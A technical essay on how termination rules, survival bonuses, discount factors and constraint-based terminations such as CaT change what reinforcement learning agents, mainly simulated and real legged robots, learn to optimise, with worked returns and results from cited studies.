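Park and colleagues define an unshaped environment as one that never terminates, because the real world never does. A roboticist could object that a real robot can't continue after breaking its leg, so a simulator that lets it get up after a fall that would wreck the hardware misrepresents the task. Park and colleagues also list as shaping the IsaacGymEnvs rule that ends the episode when a robot hand drops its object. But the hand is on a fixed stand, and once a cube has fallen out of reach, no later action could earn more reward for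 turning it. Motors also have real limits, and a policy that exceeds them is useless outside the simulator.

Control theory has long had a standard form for such tasks, the first-exit problem. The controller tries to minimise

E[c(x₀, u₀) + c(x₁, u₁) + … + c(x_{T−1}, u_{T−1}) + φ(x_T)]

where x is the state, u the command, c the cost of each step, T the first moment at which the system leaves a permitted region, and φ the cost of leaving it there. The permitted region is part of the problem from the start, and nobody regards it as a trick to help the solver. The first-exit form does ask for one thing that a termination rule lets the designer skip, which is an explicit price φ. Without one, the price of falling is the reward the robot forgoes.

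White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the most precise version of this position. She separates the environment, which consists of the states, the actions and the rule by which one state follows another, from the task, which has four parts:

- a set of policies to consider;
- a reward function;
- a discount γ(s, a, s′), which may differ for every transition from a state s to a state s′ by an action a;
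- an "interest" function, which gives the importance of each state.

With a discount that varies, the return becomes r₀ + γ₀r₁ + γ₀γ₁r₂ + …, so a single discount of 0 removes every later term. Termination is then a transition with a discount of 0, and it belongs to the task, like the reward. The robot's move back to its starting pose belongs to the environment. In most code, one "episode over" signal both cuts off the return and changes which states the agent sees next.

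White shows how much the discount can matter, using the example of a taxi that must collect a passenger and deliver them across a small grid. The taxi loses 1 point for each step except a successful pickup or delivery. It loses a little more for turning, and this extra penalty doubles when the passenger is on board. She kept these rewards fixed and changed only the discount around the pickup.

| Discount rule | What the taxi does | Total reward |
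|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at the moment of pickup, 0.99 elsewhere | Approaches the passenger from a direction that saves turns later | −7.7 |
| 0 at the moment of pickup | Saves turns on the way to the passenger and makes more afterwards | −8 |
| 0 on every arrival at the pickup point with the passenger on board | Keeps returning to the pickup point | Never delivers |

The last taxi goes back to the pickup point instead of making the delivery, because each return cuts off all future penalties and going back incurs a smaller penalty than delivering. White presents this as a warning against attaching termination to a state when the designer means an event. It also shows that a careless termination rule can ruin a task even when the reward function is correct.

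White shows that a constant discount γ does not change the ranking of policies if we weight states by how often each policy visits them, because it multiplies every policy's average reward by the same factor, 1/(1 − γ). This result does not hold when the discount varies between transitions, as it does whenever an episode can terminate.

By White's definitions, termination and discounting influence the objective as directly as the reward does. Direct influence is therefore not a good reason to treat rewards as special, although it is the common one, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it. White's position supports the roboticist who says that termination belongs to the task, but it also means that someone who reports only a "simple reward" and gives it the credit has left out part of the objective.

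### A motor's limit and a torso's limit

The reply works well for a torque limit that comes from a motor's data sheet. Suppose the motor can deliver 30 newton metres. A policy that needs 45 will work in a simulation without the limit but fail on the robot, so both the training and test environments need the limit. In Park and colleagues' terms, the limit is part of modelling. Reda and colleagues likewise say that torque limits partly define what a character can do.

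The same setting can serve other purposes. An engineer might set the torque limit to 15 because the robot moves more gently that way, which is a preference about style. Reda and colleagues suggest starting training with a high limit, so that the agent discovers how to walk, and lowering it later. This is shaping, because the extra strength is removed by the end of training. To tell which purpose a torque limit serves, we have to know where the number came from and whether it still applies when the robot is deployed, which we can't learn from the code alone.

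A limit on the torso's angle is harder to defend as a fact about the robot. A robot walking up a 15-degree ramp with its body parallel to the slope would exceed Fu and colleagues' pitch limit of about 11.5 degrees without harm. If the robot is carrying a tray of drinks, the limit is a reasonable part of the task. But it then describes what the owner wants, and a designer could have written it as a penalty in the reward. Without a tray, the limit may only be there to keep early training away from hopeless positions.

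To see whether the angle limit shaped the robot's final behavior, we could test the trained policy without the limit and compare it with the best policy we can train without it. If the policy trained without the limit does no better on the measure we care about, the limit probably only helped the search. If it leans further and walks faster, the limit was restricting the robot, and some of its upright posture came from the designer. An ordinary benchmark score can't distinguish these cases. Gymnasium's Hopper, for example, applies the same angle limit in training and testing by default, so the score leaves out anything a policy could have done beyond the limit.

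Some termination rules serve the simulation and training rather than reflecting the robot's physical limits or the behavior the designer wants. *Adaptive Undulatory Locomotion of Snake-like Robots in Dynamic Viscous Environments* (2026) rewards a snake robot for speed and energy efficiency, but ends the episode with a large penalty if the robot exceeds a maximum speed. This rule is meant to keep the simulation stable and prevent learning from collapsing early in training. It also limits the speed that the reward encourages, and whether that matters depends on how close the best gait comes to the limit.

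### Where the views disagree

The disagreement between these views comes down to four questions:

- Does ending an episode change which behaviour is best, or only how soon the agent finds it? Park and colleagues class early termination as an aid to learning, whereas White makes it part of the objective.
- Do starting states change the goal? The easy deer of Co-Reyes and colleagues disappear before the test, but a pole that starts upright gives the agent a different task from one that starts hanging down.
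- Which behaviours do the action space and the observations rule out? A data-sheet torque limit excludes only what the motor can't do. A narrow range of PD targets around a standing pose may exclude gaits that the robot could perform perfectly well.
- Do the results survive without the designer's choices? If varied terrain and a simple reward are enough, the behaviour should largely remain. If the choices were shaping, a better algorithm or more training should eventually make up for their loss. If they described the task, removing them leaves a different task, and a failure there says little about the original one.

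## Does ending an episode change which behaviour is best?

A few lines of algebra are often enough to tell whether a termination rule changes the objective or only helps the agent learn. The rule acts as a reward or penalty for whatever triggers it, and its size depends on the other rewards and the discount factor.

### The price of a fall

Suppose an episode ends when a robot falls, after T steps. Because a terminated episode pays zero from then on, the robot's return is

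r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(T−1)·r_(T−1) + 0 + 0 + …

Now let the designer add a constant c to every reward. If nothing ever terminates, each behaviour gains

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

Every behaviour gains the same amount, so their ranking stays as it was. If a fall ends the episode, the constant stops arriving at step T, and the gain is

c + γc + … + γ^(T−1)·c = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

This amount grows with T, so the constant favours behaviours that keep the robot up for longer.

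A survival bonus b is a constant of this sort. Its total can be split into two parts:

b(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) = b/(1 − γ) − γ^T · b/(1 − γ)

The part before the minus sign is the same for every behaviour, so it can't affect the ranking. The rest is a single penalty of b/(1 − γ), discounted to step T, the first step on which the fallen robot earns nothing. A survival bonus combined with termination therefore ranks behaviours exactly as if there were no bonus and each fall incurred a penalty of b/(1 − γ) points.

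The leading 1 in the Gymnasium Hopper's reward means b = 1, so with γ = 0.99 it acts as a penalty of 100 points for falling. That equals the speed reward from 50 steps at 2 metres per second. Raising γ to 0.999 would increase the penalty to 1,000 without any change to the reward function or the termination rule.

The bonus is only part of the price, because the fallen robot also forgoes its later speed reward.

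### Walking, lunging and crawling

In this example, γ = 0.99 and the reward equals forward speed. One robot walks at speed 1 forever. Another lunges forward at speed 4 for ten steps and then falls. The table gives their returns under different rules.

| Rule | Walk | Lunge and fall |
|---|---|---|
| A fall ends the episode | 100 | 38.2 |
| The episode continues, and the fallen robot crawls at 0.5 | 100 | 83.5 |
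| The episode continues, and the fallen robot crawls at 0.8 | 100 | 110.6 |
| A fall ends the episode, with a survival bonus of 1 | 200 | 47.8 |
| A fall ends the episode, with 2 subtracted from every reward | −100 | 19.1 |

If the episode continues after the fall, lunging and then crawling has the higher return once the crawling speed exceeds about 0.68. For a body that can crawl that fast, the termination rule changes which of the two behaviours is better. The reward formula is identical in the first three rows.

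The last row shows that subtracting the same amount from every reward can change which behaviour is best. Subtracting 2 still leaves faster movement with a higher reward than slower movement on every step. Without termination, it would lower every return by 200 and leave the ranking unchanged, but with termination it makes falling the better choice. The ranking flips once the designer subtracts more than 0.68, which is also the crawling speed at which lunging becomes the better choice. The two thresholds match because the ranking depends only on the gap between the fallen robot's reward and the other rewards, so lowering all the others by 0.68 has the same effect as giving the fallen robot a reward of 0.68 a step.

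In the extreme case, the reward is −1 on every step. Staying up forever is then worth −100, falling after ten steps −9.6, and falling after one step −1, so the best policy is to fall over at once. Any reward made up entirely of penalties creates this incentive, which is why Fu and colleagues needed a survival bonus of 20 times the target speed.

Falling can still be the best behaviour even when it ends the episode. If the robot could keep up its lunge for 29 steps before falling, it would earn slightly more reward than by walking forever. With the Hopper's timing, 29 steps last less than a quarter of a second. A survival bonus of 1 raises the break-even point to 51 steps.

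### When the best behaviour stays the same

Early termination does not change the best behaviour if two conditions hold. The best behaviour without the rule must never trigger it, and a robot that triggers it must have been able to avoid a negative total reward from then on if the episode had continued.

The best behaviour without the rule, A, never falls, so it earns the same with the rule. A behaviour that does fall keeps only the rewards it earned before the episode ended. Without the rule, the robot could have earned those same rewards and then later ones that add up to at least zero, so it could have done at least as well. Since A is the best behaviour without the rule, no behaviour that falls can beat it with the rule, and A remains the best.

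When both conditions hold, termination is purely an aid to learning, as Park and colleagues describe it, and only affects how soon the agent finds A. Whether the conditions hold depends on the body and the physics as well as the reward, so reading the reward function isn't enough to tell. A one-legged hopper that can barely move on its side probably satisfies the first condition, but a humanoid that can slide or crawl quickly may not.

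The second condition fails when the reward consists mainly of penalties. *LOCU* (2026), a method for training with several constraints at once, uses a locomotion reward that penalises errors in following a commanded velocity. If the robot falls, the episode continues to the time limit with the state and reward held fixed, to prevent "termination effects from confounding constraint evaluation". A robot that falls while missing its target speed therefore receives the same penalty at every remaining step, whereas an ordinary termination rule would end the penalties at the fall.

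### Survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5

Reda and colleagues trained their two-legged walker with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step. At their discount factor of 0.99, these bonuses correspond to penalties of 0, 100 and 500 for a fall. They left the bonus out of the test scores to make the comparison fair. The default bonus of 1 did far better than the others. Without a bonus the walker ended up falling forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced and never took a step.

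Even with a bonus of 5, walking without falling earns more than standing still, because the walker collects the whole bonus and is also rewarded for speed. Reda and colleagues therefore describe both failures as local optima, behaviours that beat all similar ones but not the best one. The bonus changed which of the two the search got stuck in.

It can also make standing still the better choice for an agent that can't yet walk reliably. Suppose walking earns 1 per step for speed and standing earns nothing for it, while both earn the bonus b. Suppose also that a walker falls with probability p on each step and a standing robot never does. Then

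- standing is worth b/(1 − γ);
- walking is worth (1 + b)/(1 − γ(1 − p));
- walking is worth more if p is below (1 − γ)/(γb).

With γ = 0.99 and b = 1, walking scores higher than standing if the robot falls less than once in about 99 steps. With b = 5, it must fall less than once in about 495 steps. Early attempts at walking are unlikely to be that steady, so with a large bonus most of them score worse than standing.

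Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, ran into the same problem using a very different algorithm. Their method changes the policy's weights in random directions, runs whole episodes with each change, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored higher. The Humanoid in OpenAI's Gym received a bonus of 5 per step, so a humanoid that stood still for all 1,000 steps scored almost 5,000, and one that toppled forward at the very end scored more than 5,000. Other researchers had used scores of 2,500 and 5,280 as thresholds for success on this task. Mania and colleagues did not consider these meaningful for locomotion and used 6,000 instead.

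With the bonuses in place, random search found policies that stood still for a thousand steps. Mania and colleagues then subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for evaluation. The resulting humanoids scored over 11,500, then the highest reported reward, with at most 5,000 coming from the bonus. They suggest the bonus was originally meant to help policies that choose actions partly at random, because random actions keep the body moving anyway.

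Removing the bonus helped Mania and colleagues' robots but hurt Reda and colleagues' walker. The discount factor may be one reason, though the groups also used different algorithms and simulators. Mania and colleagues used random search, which adds up an episode's rewards without discounting. In a 1,000-step episode, a robot that earns 1 point per step for forward progress and falls after ten steps loses 990 undiscounted points, but only about 90 when γ = 0.99. Lost progress alone may have been enough to deter falls in Mania and colleagues' robots but not in Reda and colleagues' walker. Neither group tested this explanation.

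Falls also made the search less stable. As the Humanoid improved, a small change to its policy could still make it fall early, so the rewards of similar policies varied more and more. Mania and colleagues compensated by dividing each update by the spread of the rewards. They estimate that without this correction, the updates at iteration 300 would have been a thousand times larger than at the start.

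### Why time limits need different treatment

If an algorithm treats a time limit as a termination, a healthy robot that reaches the limit loses its future reward just as a fallen one does. Ten steps before the limit, walking on is worth only 9.6 points because the rewards are about to stop. Lunging is worth 38.2, and the robot loses nothing by falling afterwards. The best policy is therefore to walk until the limit is near and then lunge.

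In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained an agent in Gym's Hopper on episodes of 300 steps and included the remaining time in its observation. The agent learned to hop efficiently and then leap towards the end of the episode, which they call a "photo finish". This is the right behaviour for a task that ends after 300 steps.

Most agents don't observe how much time remains in an episode. Such an agent may reach the same posture sometimes with hundreds of steps left and sometimes with two, and its estimate of future reward settles near an average of the two cases. Pardo and colleagues compared PPO with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 control tasks, using ten random seeds. Including it significantly improved performance and stability. Without it, PPO with γ = 0.99 often kept up at first and then levelled off, because a better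 agent survives longer and hits the time limit more often. With γ = 1, PPO without the remaining time often became unstable, and one Hopper agent learned to stay in place and collect the survival bonus.

If the robot is meant to keep going indefinitely, the fix is to treat the time limit as a truncation and keep the estimate V(s′) in the learning target (bootstrapping). In the example, walking for the last ten steps is then worth 9.6 points plus the discounted value of walking on, about 90.4. The total is 100 again, so lunging is no longer better than walking.

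Pardo and colleagues trained a Hopper this way on episodes of about two seconds, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or more than two hours of simulated time. Standard PPO did significantly worse. The difference was also large in a task where a ball pushes a cube to a series of targets, with one point for each target reached. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. An algorithm that treats the 50-step limit as termination assigns no value to leaving the cube in a good position for the next target.

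Reda and colleagues found significant improvements with TD3, especially for the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more readily. But the remedy depends on good estimates. If the agent has no experience beyond the first two seconds, V(s′) is a guess. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states so that short episodes still cover enough situations.

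Bootstrapping at the time limit changes the agent's objective as well as how accurately it learns. With the same reward function, an agent that bootstraps when the episode is cut off at 300 steps learns to do well indefinitely, while an agent that treats the cutoff as a true ending learns to do well for 300 steps.

### Using termination to express a preference

Designers sometimes use termination deliberately to control style. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) treats time-outs as truncation, as Pardo and colleagues recommend, but ends an episode if any part of a four-legged robot except its feet touches the ground. One stated purpose is to stop the policy from exploiting "idiosyncratic or non-upright behaviors". The rule therefore adds a preference about posture without changing the reward function.

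A person's wishes can also enter the task through termination alone. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022) built a driving game in which the agent earns reward for overtaking other cars. They asked five people to watch recorded drives and stop the car in situations of "continual discomfort", then used the 512 terminations to train a model of when a passenger would step in. This model ended episodes in the game, and the reward function had no term for comfort.

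An ordinary learning algorithm scored 4.9 in this game. Subtracting a fixed penalty at each termination raised the score to 7.4. Tennenholtz and colleagues' method, which learned to predict terminations and used the predicted probability that the episode would continue as the discount factor, scored 8.3. Without that changing discount, its score fell to 5.9. Scores varied by about 0.3 to 1.8 between runs, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

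All these agents faced the same passengers, and their scores included only the reward for driving. A smooth drive scored higher because it lasted longer. The passengers' comfort was therefore part of the objective, although the reward had no term for it.

### Constraints as Terminations

Robot designers often have dozens of limits in mind, on torques, joint speeds, collisions and posture. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) proposes ending the episode as soon as the agent breaks any of them, an approach called ET-MDP. The paper notes that locomotion researchers were already doing this when they ended episodes on falls. It gives two practical reasons for the approach. The agent has fewer policies to search through, and it doesn't need to learn what to do after a violation that an ideal policy would never commit.

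The method enforces the limits only if the return from continuing is high enough. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, note that a designer can guarantee this by adding a large enough constant to the reward. By the calculation above, adding a constant c increases the return lost through a violation by c/(1 − γ), just as a survival bonus does.

Chane-Sane and colleagues identified a weakness in ending the episode outright. A robot at the start of training breaks some limit on almost every step, so it almost never receives any reward to learn from. Their alternative, Constraints as Terminations or CaT, gives each violation only a probability of ending the future reward. That probability, δ, is

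δ = the largest, over all constraints i, of pᵢ × min(1, violationᵢ / mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is a running average of the worst recent violations of constraint i, and pᵢ is the highest termination probability that constraint i can cause. If the robot stays within every limit, δ is 0. A small violation gives a small δ, so the robot gets more reward by reducing a violation even if it can't yet eliminate it. The running average shrinks as the robot improves, so a violation of the same size then gives a larger δ.

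The algorithm multiplies the current reward by 1 − δ and changes the discount on all later rewards from γ to γ(1 − δ), instead of ending the episode at random. The simulated robot keeps moving, and only the reward credited to its actions shrinks. In White's terms, this is a discount that varies from one transition to the next.

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and γ = 0.99, so its return is 100. Under CaT, a single violation with δ = 0.25 cuts the return to 75. Violations on every step cut it to 16 with δ = 0.05 and to 2.9 with δ = 0.25. A fixed penalty subtracts the same number of points from a beginner as from an expert, whereas CaT removes a share of all future reward, so a violation reduces the return by more as the robot gets better at its task.

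Chane-Sane and colleagues used more than 60 constraint terms when they applied CaT to Solo-12, a light four-legged robot. Most of these terms repeat a limit for each joint or foot.

| Purpose | Constraint | Limit or target |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Knee or body touching the ground | None allowed |
| Safety | Contact force on each foot | 50 newtons |
| Safety | Torque at each joint | 3 newton metres |
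| Safety | Speed of each joint | 16 rad/s |
| Safety | Acceleration of each joint | 800 rad/s² |
| Safety | Rate of change of each command | 80 rad/s |
| Style, on flat ground | Tilt of the body | 0.1 rad |
| Style, on flat ground | Hip angle | 0.2 rad |
| Style, on flat ground | Time each foot spends in the air | 0.25 s |
| Style, on flat ground | Feet on the ground while moving | 2 |
| Style, on flat ground | Posture when told to stand | The default pose |

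The constraints on collisions and foot forces were hard, meaning pᵢ was 1. For the other constraints, pᵢ rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so that the robot could explore at first and had to be more careful later.

Chane-Sane and colleagues compared CaT with three alternatives on flat ground in simulation, using four training runs for each. The first was modelled on ET-MDP. The second kept CaT's formula but made every constraint hard. The third, N-P3O, builds penalties for violations into the learning algorithm.

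| Method | Total reward | Time with a joint over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Modelled on ET-MDP | 0 | Not applicable |
| CaT, all constraints hard | 0 | Not applicable |
| N-P3O | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

The first two methods learned nothing because the robot never got far enough to find a gait that keeps within every limit. Such a gait would earn the same under both of them as under CaT, so this result doesn't mean that it ranked lower under them. Their failure is the clearest evidence in these experiments that the form of a termination rule can decide whether learning succeeds. The comparison with N-P3O is less reliable, because Chane-Sane and colleagues built their own version of it and had to move two style constraints into its reward to make it converge.

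### When constraints define the whole task

In the experiments above, the reward measured how well the robot followed a commanded velocity. Chane-Sane and colleagues also trained a version in which velocity tracking was a constraint, with a tolerance of 0.2 metres per second for linear velocity and 0.2 radians per second for angular velocity. The method still needs some positive reward to take away, but that reward no longer has to depend on the task.

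They tested both versions on the real robot, with ten attempts at each obstacle for each of four training runs. They also tested a version that enforced the style constraints everywhere, not only on flat ground.

| Version | Stairs, forwards | Stairs, sideways | Slope | Platform | Average success | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task in the reward | 100% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 79.4% | 0.5% |
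| Task in the constraints | 97.5% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Style always enforced | 50% | 40% | 30% | 17.5% | 34.4% | 3.7% |

The version with the task in its constraints succeeded more often overall, mostly because it climbed stairs sideways, which the other version often did not attempt. It also exceeded the torque limit more often. Chane-Sane and colleagues suspect that it more readily explored unsafe movements to satisfy the tracking constraint. Because δ equals the worst violation, a robot that is far from its commanded speed may lose no extra reward by exceeding a motor's torque limit to catch up.

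When style was enforced everywhere, the termination rule did change which behaviour was best. A robot must tilt its body to climb a platform about as high as itself, and a constraint that keeps the body level penalises that movement. In another demonstration, Chane-Sane and colleagues added a single constraint on maximum body height, and the robot learned to walk in a crouch.

### SoloParkour and later work

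Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024), in *SoloParkour*, extended CaT to a harder task, in which Solo-12 used a depth camera to climb, leap and crawl. The main reward was the robot's speed in the commanded direction, capped at the commanded speed. In an appendix, they add a survival bonus of 0.5 per step and set any negative total reward to zero.

CaT doesn't work properly without such a floor. If a robot's expected future return is −20, a violation with δ = 0.25 raises it to −15, so the robot gains by breaking the limit. The same incentive makes a robot with a reward of −1 per step fall over at once. At γ = 0.99, the bonus of 0.5 also adds 50 points to the return lost when termination is certain. The one-line reward for speed therefore omits a bonus that affects how strictly the robot obeys its constraints.

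A first policy was trained with full knowledge of the terrain, which takes little computation in simulation. The camera policy then learned partly from recordings of the first policy and partly from its own attempts. Because old recordings stayed in use while the limits tightened, the program stored the size of each violation and recalculated δ every time it reused a step.

On the real robot, the camera policy climbed a 40-centimetre step, one and a half times the robot's height, in 85% of trials. It leapt a 35-centimetre gap in 70% of trials and crawled under obstacles 20 centimetres above the ground in every trial.

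The researchers also trained a camera policy without CaT's terminations, still using recordings from the constrained first policy. In simulation it completed more of the terrain but broke the limits far more often, and the researchers judged it unsuitable for the real robot. Because the robot got further without the terminations, they must have been preventing movements that earned more reward, not only making the search easier.

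The real robot did exceed one limit, the current its batteries could supply, and probably damaged them. Neither the simulation nor the constraints included that limit, so training did not discourage the agent from exceeding it.

Researchers have since used CaT on other robots. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) applies it to Bolt, a two-legged robot that balances on point feet. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) combines it with examples of natural movement to train robots that walk and handle objects. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for a legged robot with an arm and cites the method's ease of use. Kordos and colleagues, whose own termination limits build on CaT, report that another group has extended it to a simulated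 humanoid driven by muscles.

*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) applies CaT outside locomotion, to catching a tumbling object and stopping its spin. A main reason for choosing CaT was that it divides each violation by the recent maximum for that constraint, which puts torques, distances and speeds on the same scale. Another advantage, according to the paper, is that δ depends only on the worst violation, so a designer can add a constraint without retuning the others.

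*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) explicitly states a drawback of that choice. Several violations at once are penalised no more than the worst of them alone. If excessive torque already gives δ = 0.2, a joint-speed violation that would give 0.15 on its own adds nothing to the penalty. The added penalty for breaking each limit then depends on which other limits the designer has included and how badly the robot is breaking them at that moment.

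## What agents learn when the reward carries no information

Tennenholtz and colleagues' driving game had no reward term for comfort, but it rewarded overtaking. A stricter test is to make the reward uninformative, for instance by giving the same reward on every step, and see what the agent learns from the rest of the environment.

If falling ends the episode, a constant positive reward should in theory teach the agent to stay up, and a constant negative reward should teach it to fall immediately. If the reward is 0 at every step, or if nothing ends the episode, no behaviour earns more reward than any other.

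### A constant reward on the Hopper

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) ran this test in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, a study of adversarial imitation learning. In this method, the agent learns from recordings of an expert and never receives the task's own reward. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given state and action came from the expert. The agent gets more reward when D is higher, so it learns to act like the expert.

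There are several ways to turn D into a reward. The resulting rewards all increase with D but differ in sign, which matters because most implementations treat all reward after an episode ends as zero.

| Reward | Sign | Effect if episodes can end early |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Always positive | Works as a survival bonus |
| log D | Always negative | Works as a penalty for every step |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either, but mostly negative early in training | Encourages an untrained agent to end the episode |

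The last formula starts out negative because the discriminator can easily tell an untrained agent from an expert.

Kostrikov and colleagues then used the always-positive reward with an untrained discriminator, fixing D at 0.5. The agent saw no demonstrations and received about 0.69 on every step, whatever it did. On Gym's Hopper it still scored about 1,000 points on the task's real reward, a third of the expert's score. It also beat behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's recorded actions, though cloning had a handicap because the researchers kept only every twentieth step of the recordings.

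A Hopper that stands still for a full episode of 1,000 steps collects 1,000 points from the survival bonus alone, which is about what the agent scored. The agent may have moved forward a little and fallen before the episode ended, but its reward did not favour that. The termination rule was therefore enough for the agent to learn to stay upright, though probably not to hop.

This result has few other explanations, because the agent had no expert data to copy and a constant reward without termination would have made every behaviour equally good. Kostrikov and colleagues warn imitation researchers that if an agent can do this well with a constant positive reward, a good score on such a task is weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything.

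### When success ends the episode

The same positive reward is counterproductive if episodes end on success. In a three-state example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The agent could instead go from state 2 back to state 1 before finishing.

Half of the agent's moves are then from 1 to 2, as are half of the expert's, so an ideal discriminator gives that move D = 1/2. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the agent's, which gives D = 2/3. The move back never occurs in the expert's recordings and earns about 0. With natural logarithms and γ = 0.99, the returns are

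- direct route: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78
- detour: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

The detour yields a higher return even though the discriminator is working perfectly. If the rewards stayed fixed, going back and forth forever would yield a return of about 35.

The problem also appeared on a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of three blocks, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. With the always-positive reward and 600 human demonstrations, the agent failed completely to imitate the people. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by having the discriminator score the absorbing state as well. If r_end is the learned reward for being in that state, ending the episode is worth γ·r_end/(1 − γ) instead of zero. That value is high if the expert's episodes end and low if the expert avoids ending them. With this change, the agent quickly learned the arm tasks.

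According to *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), when an episode can end for several reasons, the remedy doesn't distinguish reaching the goal from ending in some other way, and it may give a high reward for both. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for imitation and reward learning, includes two small environments for detecting the underlying bias. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one and −1 in the other, so an algorithm that always prolongs episodes does well in the first and badly in the second. *DERAIL* warns that scores are "spuriously high" when an algorithm's bias happens to suit the task.

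### Curiosity without an end-of-episode signal

Curiosity-driven agents generate their own reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), agents trained in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, without reward from the task. A network predicted a compressed description of the next image, and the agent's reward was the squared error of that prediction, so the agent received more reward for events that the network predicted badly.

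A squared error can't be negative, so if episodes ended at death as usual, this reward would also encourage survival, whatever it measured. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent given +1 for each step alive and 0 on death can score highly in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. To stay alive, the agent has to keep hitting the ball, which breaks bricks. They concluded that the end-of-episode signal leaks information about the true reward, so they removed it. The algorithm kept its estimate of future reward when the agent died, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for time limits.

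The agents still learned to play. They scored higher than a randomly acting agent in roughly 70% of the Atari games, although that is a low bar and in some games they did worse than random. A four-legged Ant learned to move in a way that looked like walking. Burda and colleagues judged this movement from video because a curious Ant may go in any direction, which makes the usual distance score a poor measure of how well it walks.

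Termination still affected these agents, because the researchers had removed only one of its two effects. Death no longer cut off the return, but it still sent the agent back to the start of the game, which it had seen so often that its predictions were good and its reward was low. In Breakout, dying restores the full wall of bricks, whereas a half-broken wall keeps producing new patterns. Burda and colleagues found that their agents avoided dying for this reason. Dying still reduced their reward, by an amount that now depended on how familiar the start of the game was.

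Burda and colleagues also offer a rival explanation: game designers reward players with new things to see, so an agent that seeks novelty will make progress whether or not dying lowers its reward. Restarting the game at a random point after each death could help separate the two explanations, because dying would no longer lead somewhere dull. They report no such run. They also give no scores for the same curiosity-driven agents with the end-of-episode signal restored, so we don't know how much the signal would have added.

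### DIAYN on two Hoppers

DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") also trains an agent without a task reward. The agent receives a number that stands for a skill, and a discriminator predicts that number from the states the agent visits. The agent earns reward when the prediction is good, so it learns a set of behaviours that are easy to tell apart.

DIAYN learned a variety of moving skills on Gym's Hopper, which has early termination. Voelcker and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Control Suite's Hopper, which has no early termination. They trained 20 skills and show eight, from one training run. In nearly all eight, the robot settled into a fixed pose within 50 to 100 steps and held it for the rest of the episode.

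DIAYN's discriminator can easily recognise a fixed pose, and the Control Suite's Hopper can lie on the floor in many different poses. Gym's Hopper can't, because the episode ends when its height or tilt goes outside set limits. Few distinct poses are possible within those limits, so the agent has a reason to distinguish its skills by movement instead. Voelcker and colleagues conclude that early termination is part of what makes DIAYN behave as intended.

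The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of termination. DIAYN ignores the task rewards, so they can't explain the difference, but the Control Suite's robot also has an extra joint, which allows more poses, and starts in a random position, from which it may have to get up before it can hop. The researchers also used their own reimplementation of DIAYN. The natural control would have been to run DIAYN on a Gym Hopper with termination switched off. They trained other algorithms, which use the task reward, on that robot, but they report no DIAYN run.

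### Recorded data with the wrong reward

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try out actions during training. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in such recordings with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They tested five algorithms on 15 locomotion datasets from D4RL, a standard collection, and ran each final setting with ten random seeds.

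On some datasets, the wrong rewards barely hurt performance. The table gives average episode lengths for ATAC, one of the algorithms, out of a maximum of 1,000 steps. The "medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy.

| Recordings | Length in the data | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random policy | 22 | 79 | 567 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
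| Hopper, medium policy | 457 | 808 | 840 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Two-legged walker, medium policy | 840 | 977 | 990 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |

Li and colleagues explain this by two things working together. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning that they assign a low value to actions whose consequences the recordings don't cover. The recordings, meanwhile, stop when the robot falls. An agent that wants to remain in familiar territory for a long time must therefore stay on its feet. In effect the algorithm solves

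maximise the return under the wrong reward, without leaving the states and actions in the data.

When the reward is zero, only the constraint remains. Li and colleagues prove that sufficiently pessimistic algorithms approximately solve this constrained problem, and they call the resulting tendency a survival instinct.

The termination rule thus affects the agent through the data, not through the usual zero future reward after a fall, because before training with the wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the steps in which the robot fell. Had they kept those steps, falling would have counted as familiar too, and with negated rewards the agent would have had an incentive to fall and stop the losses.

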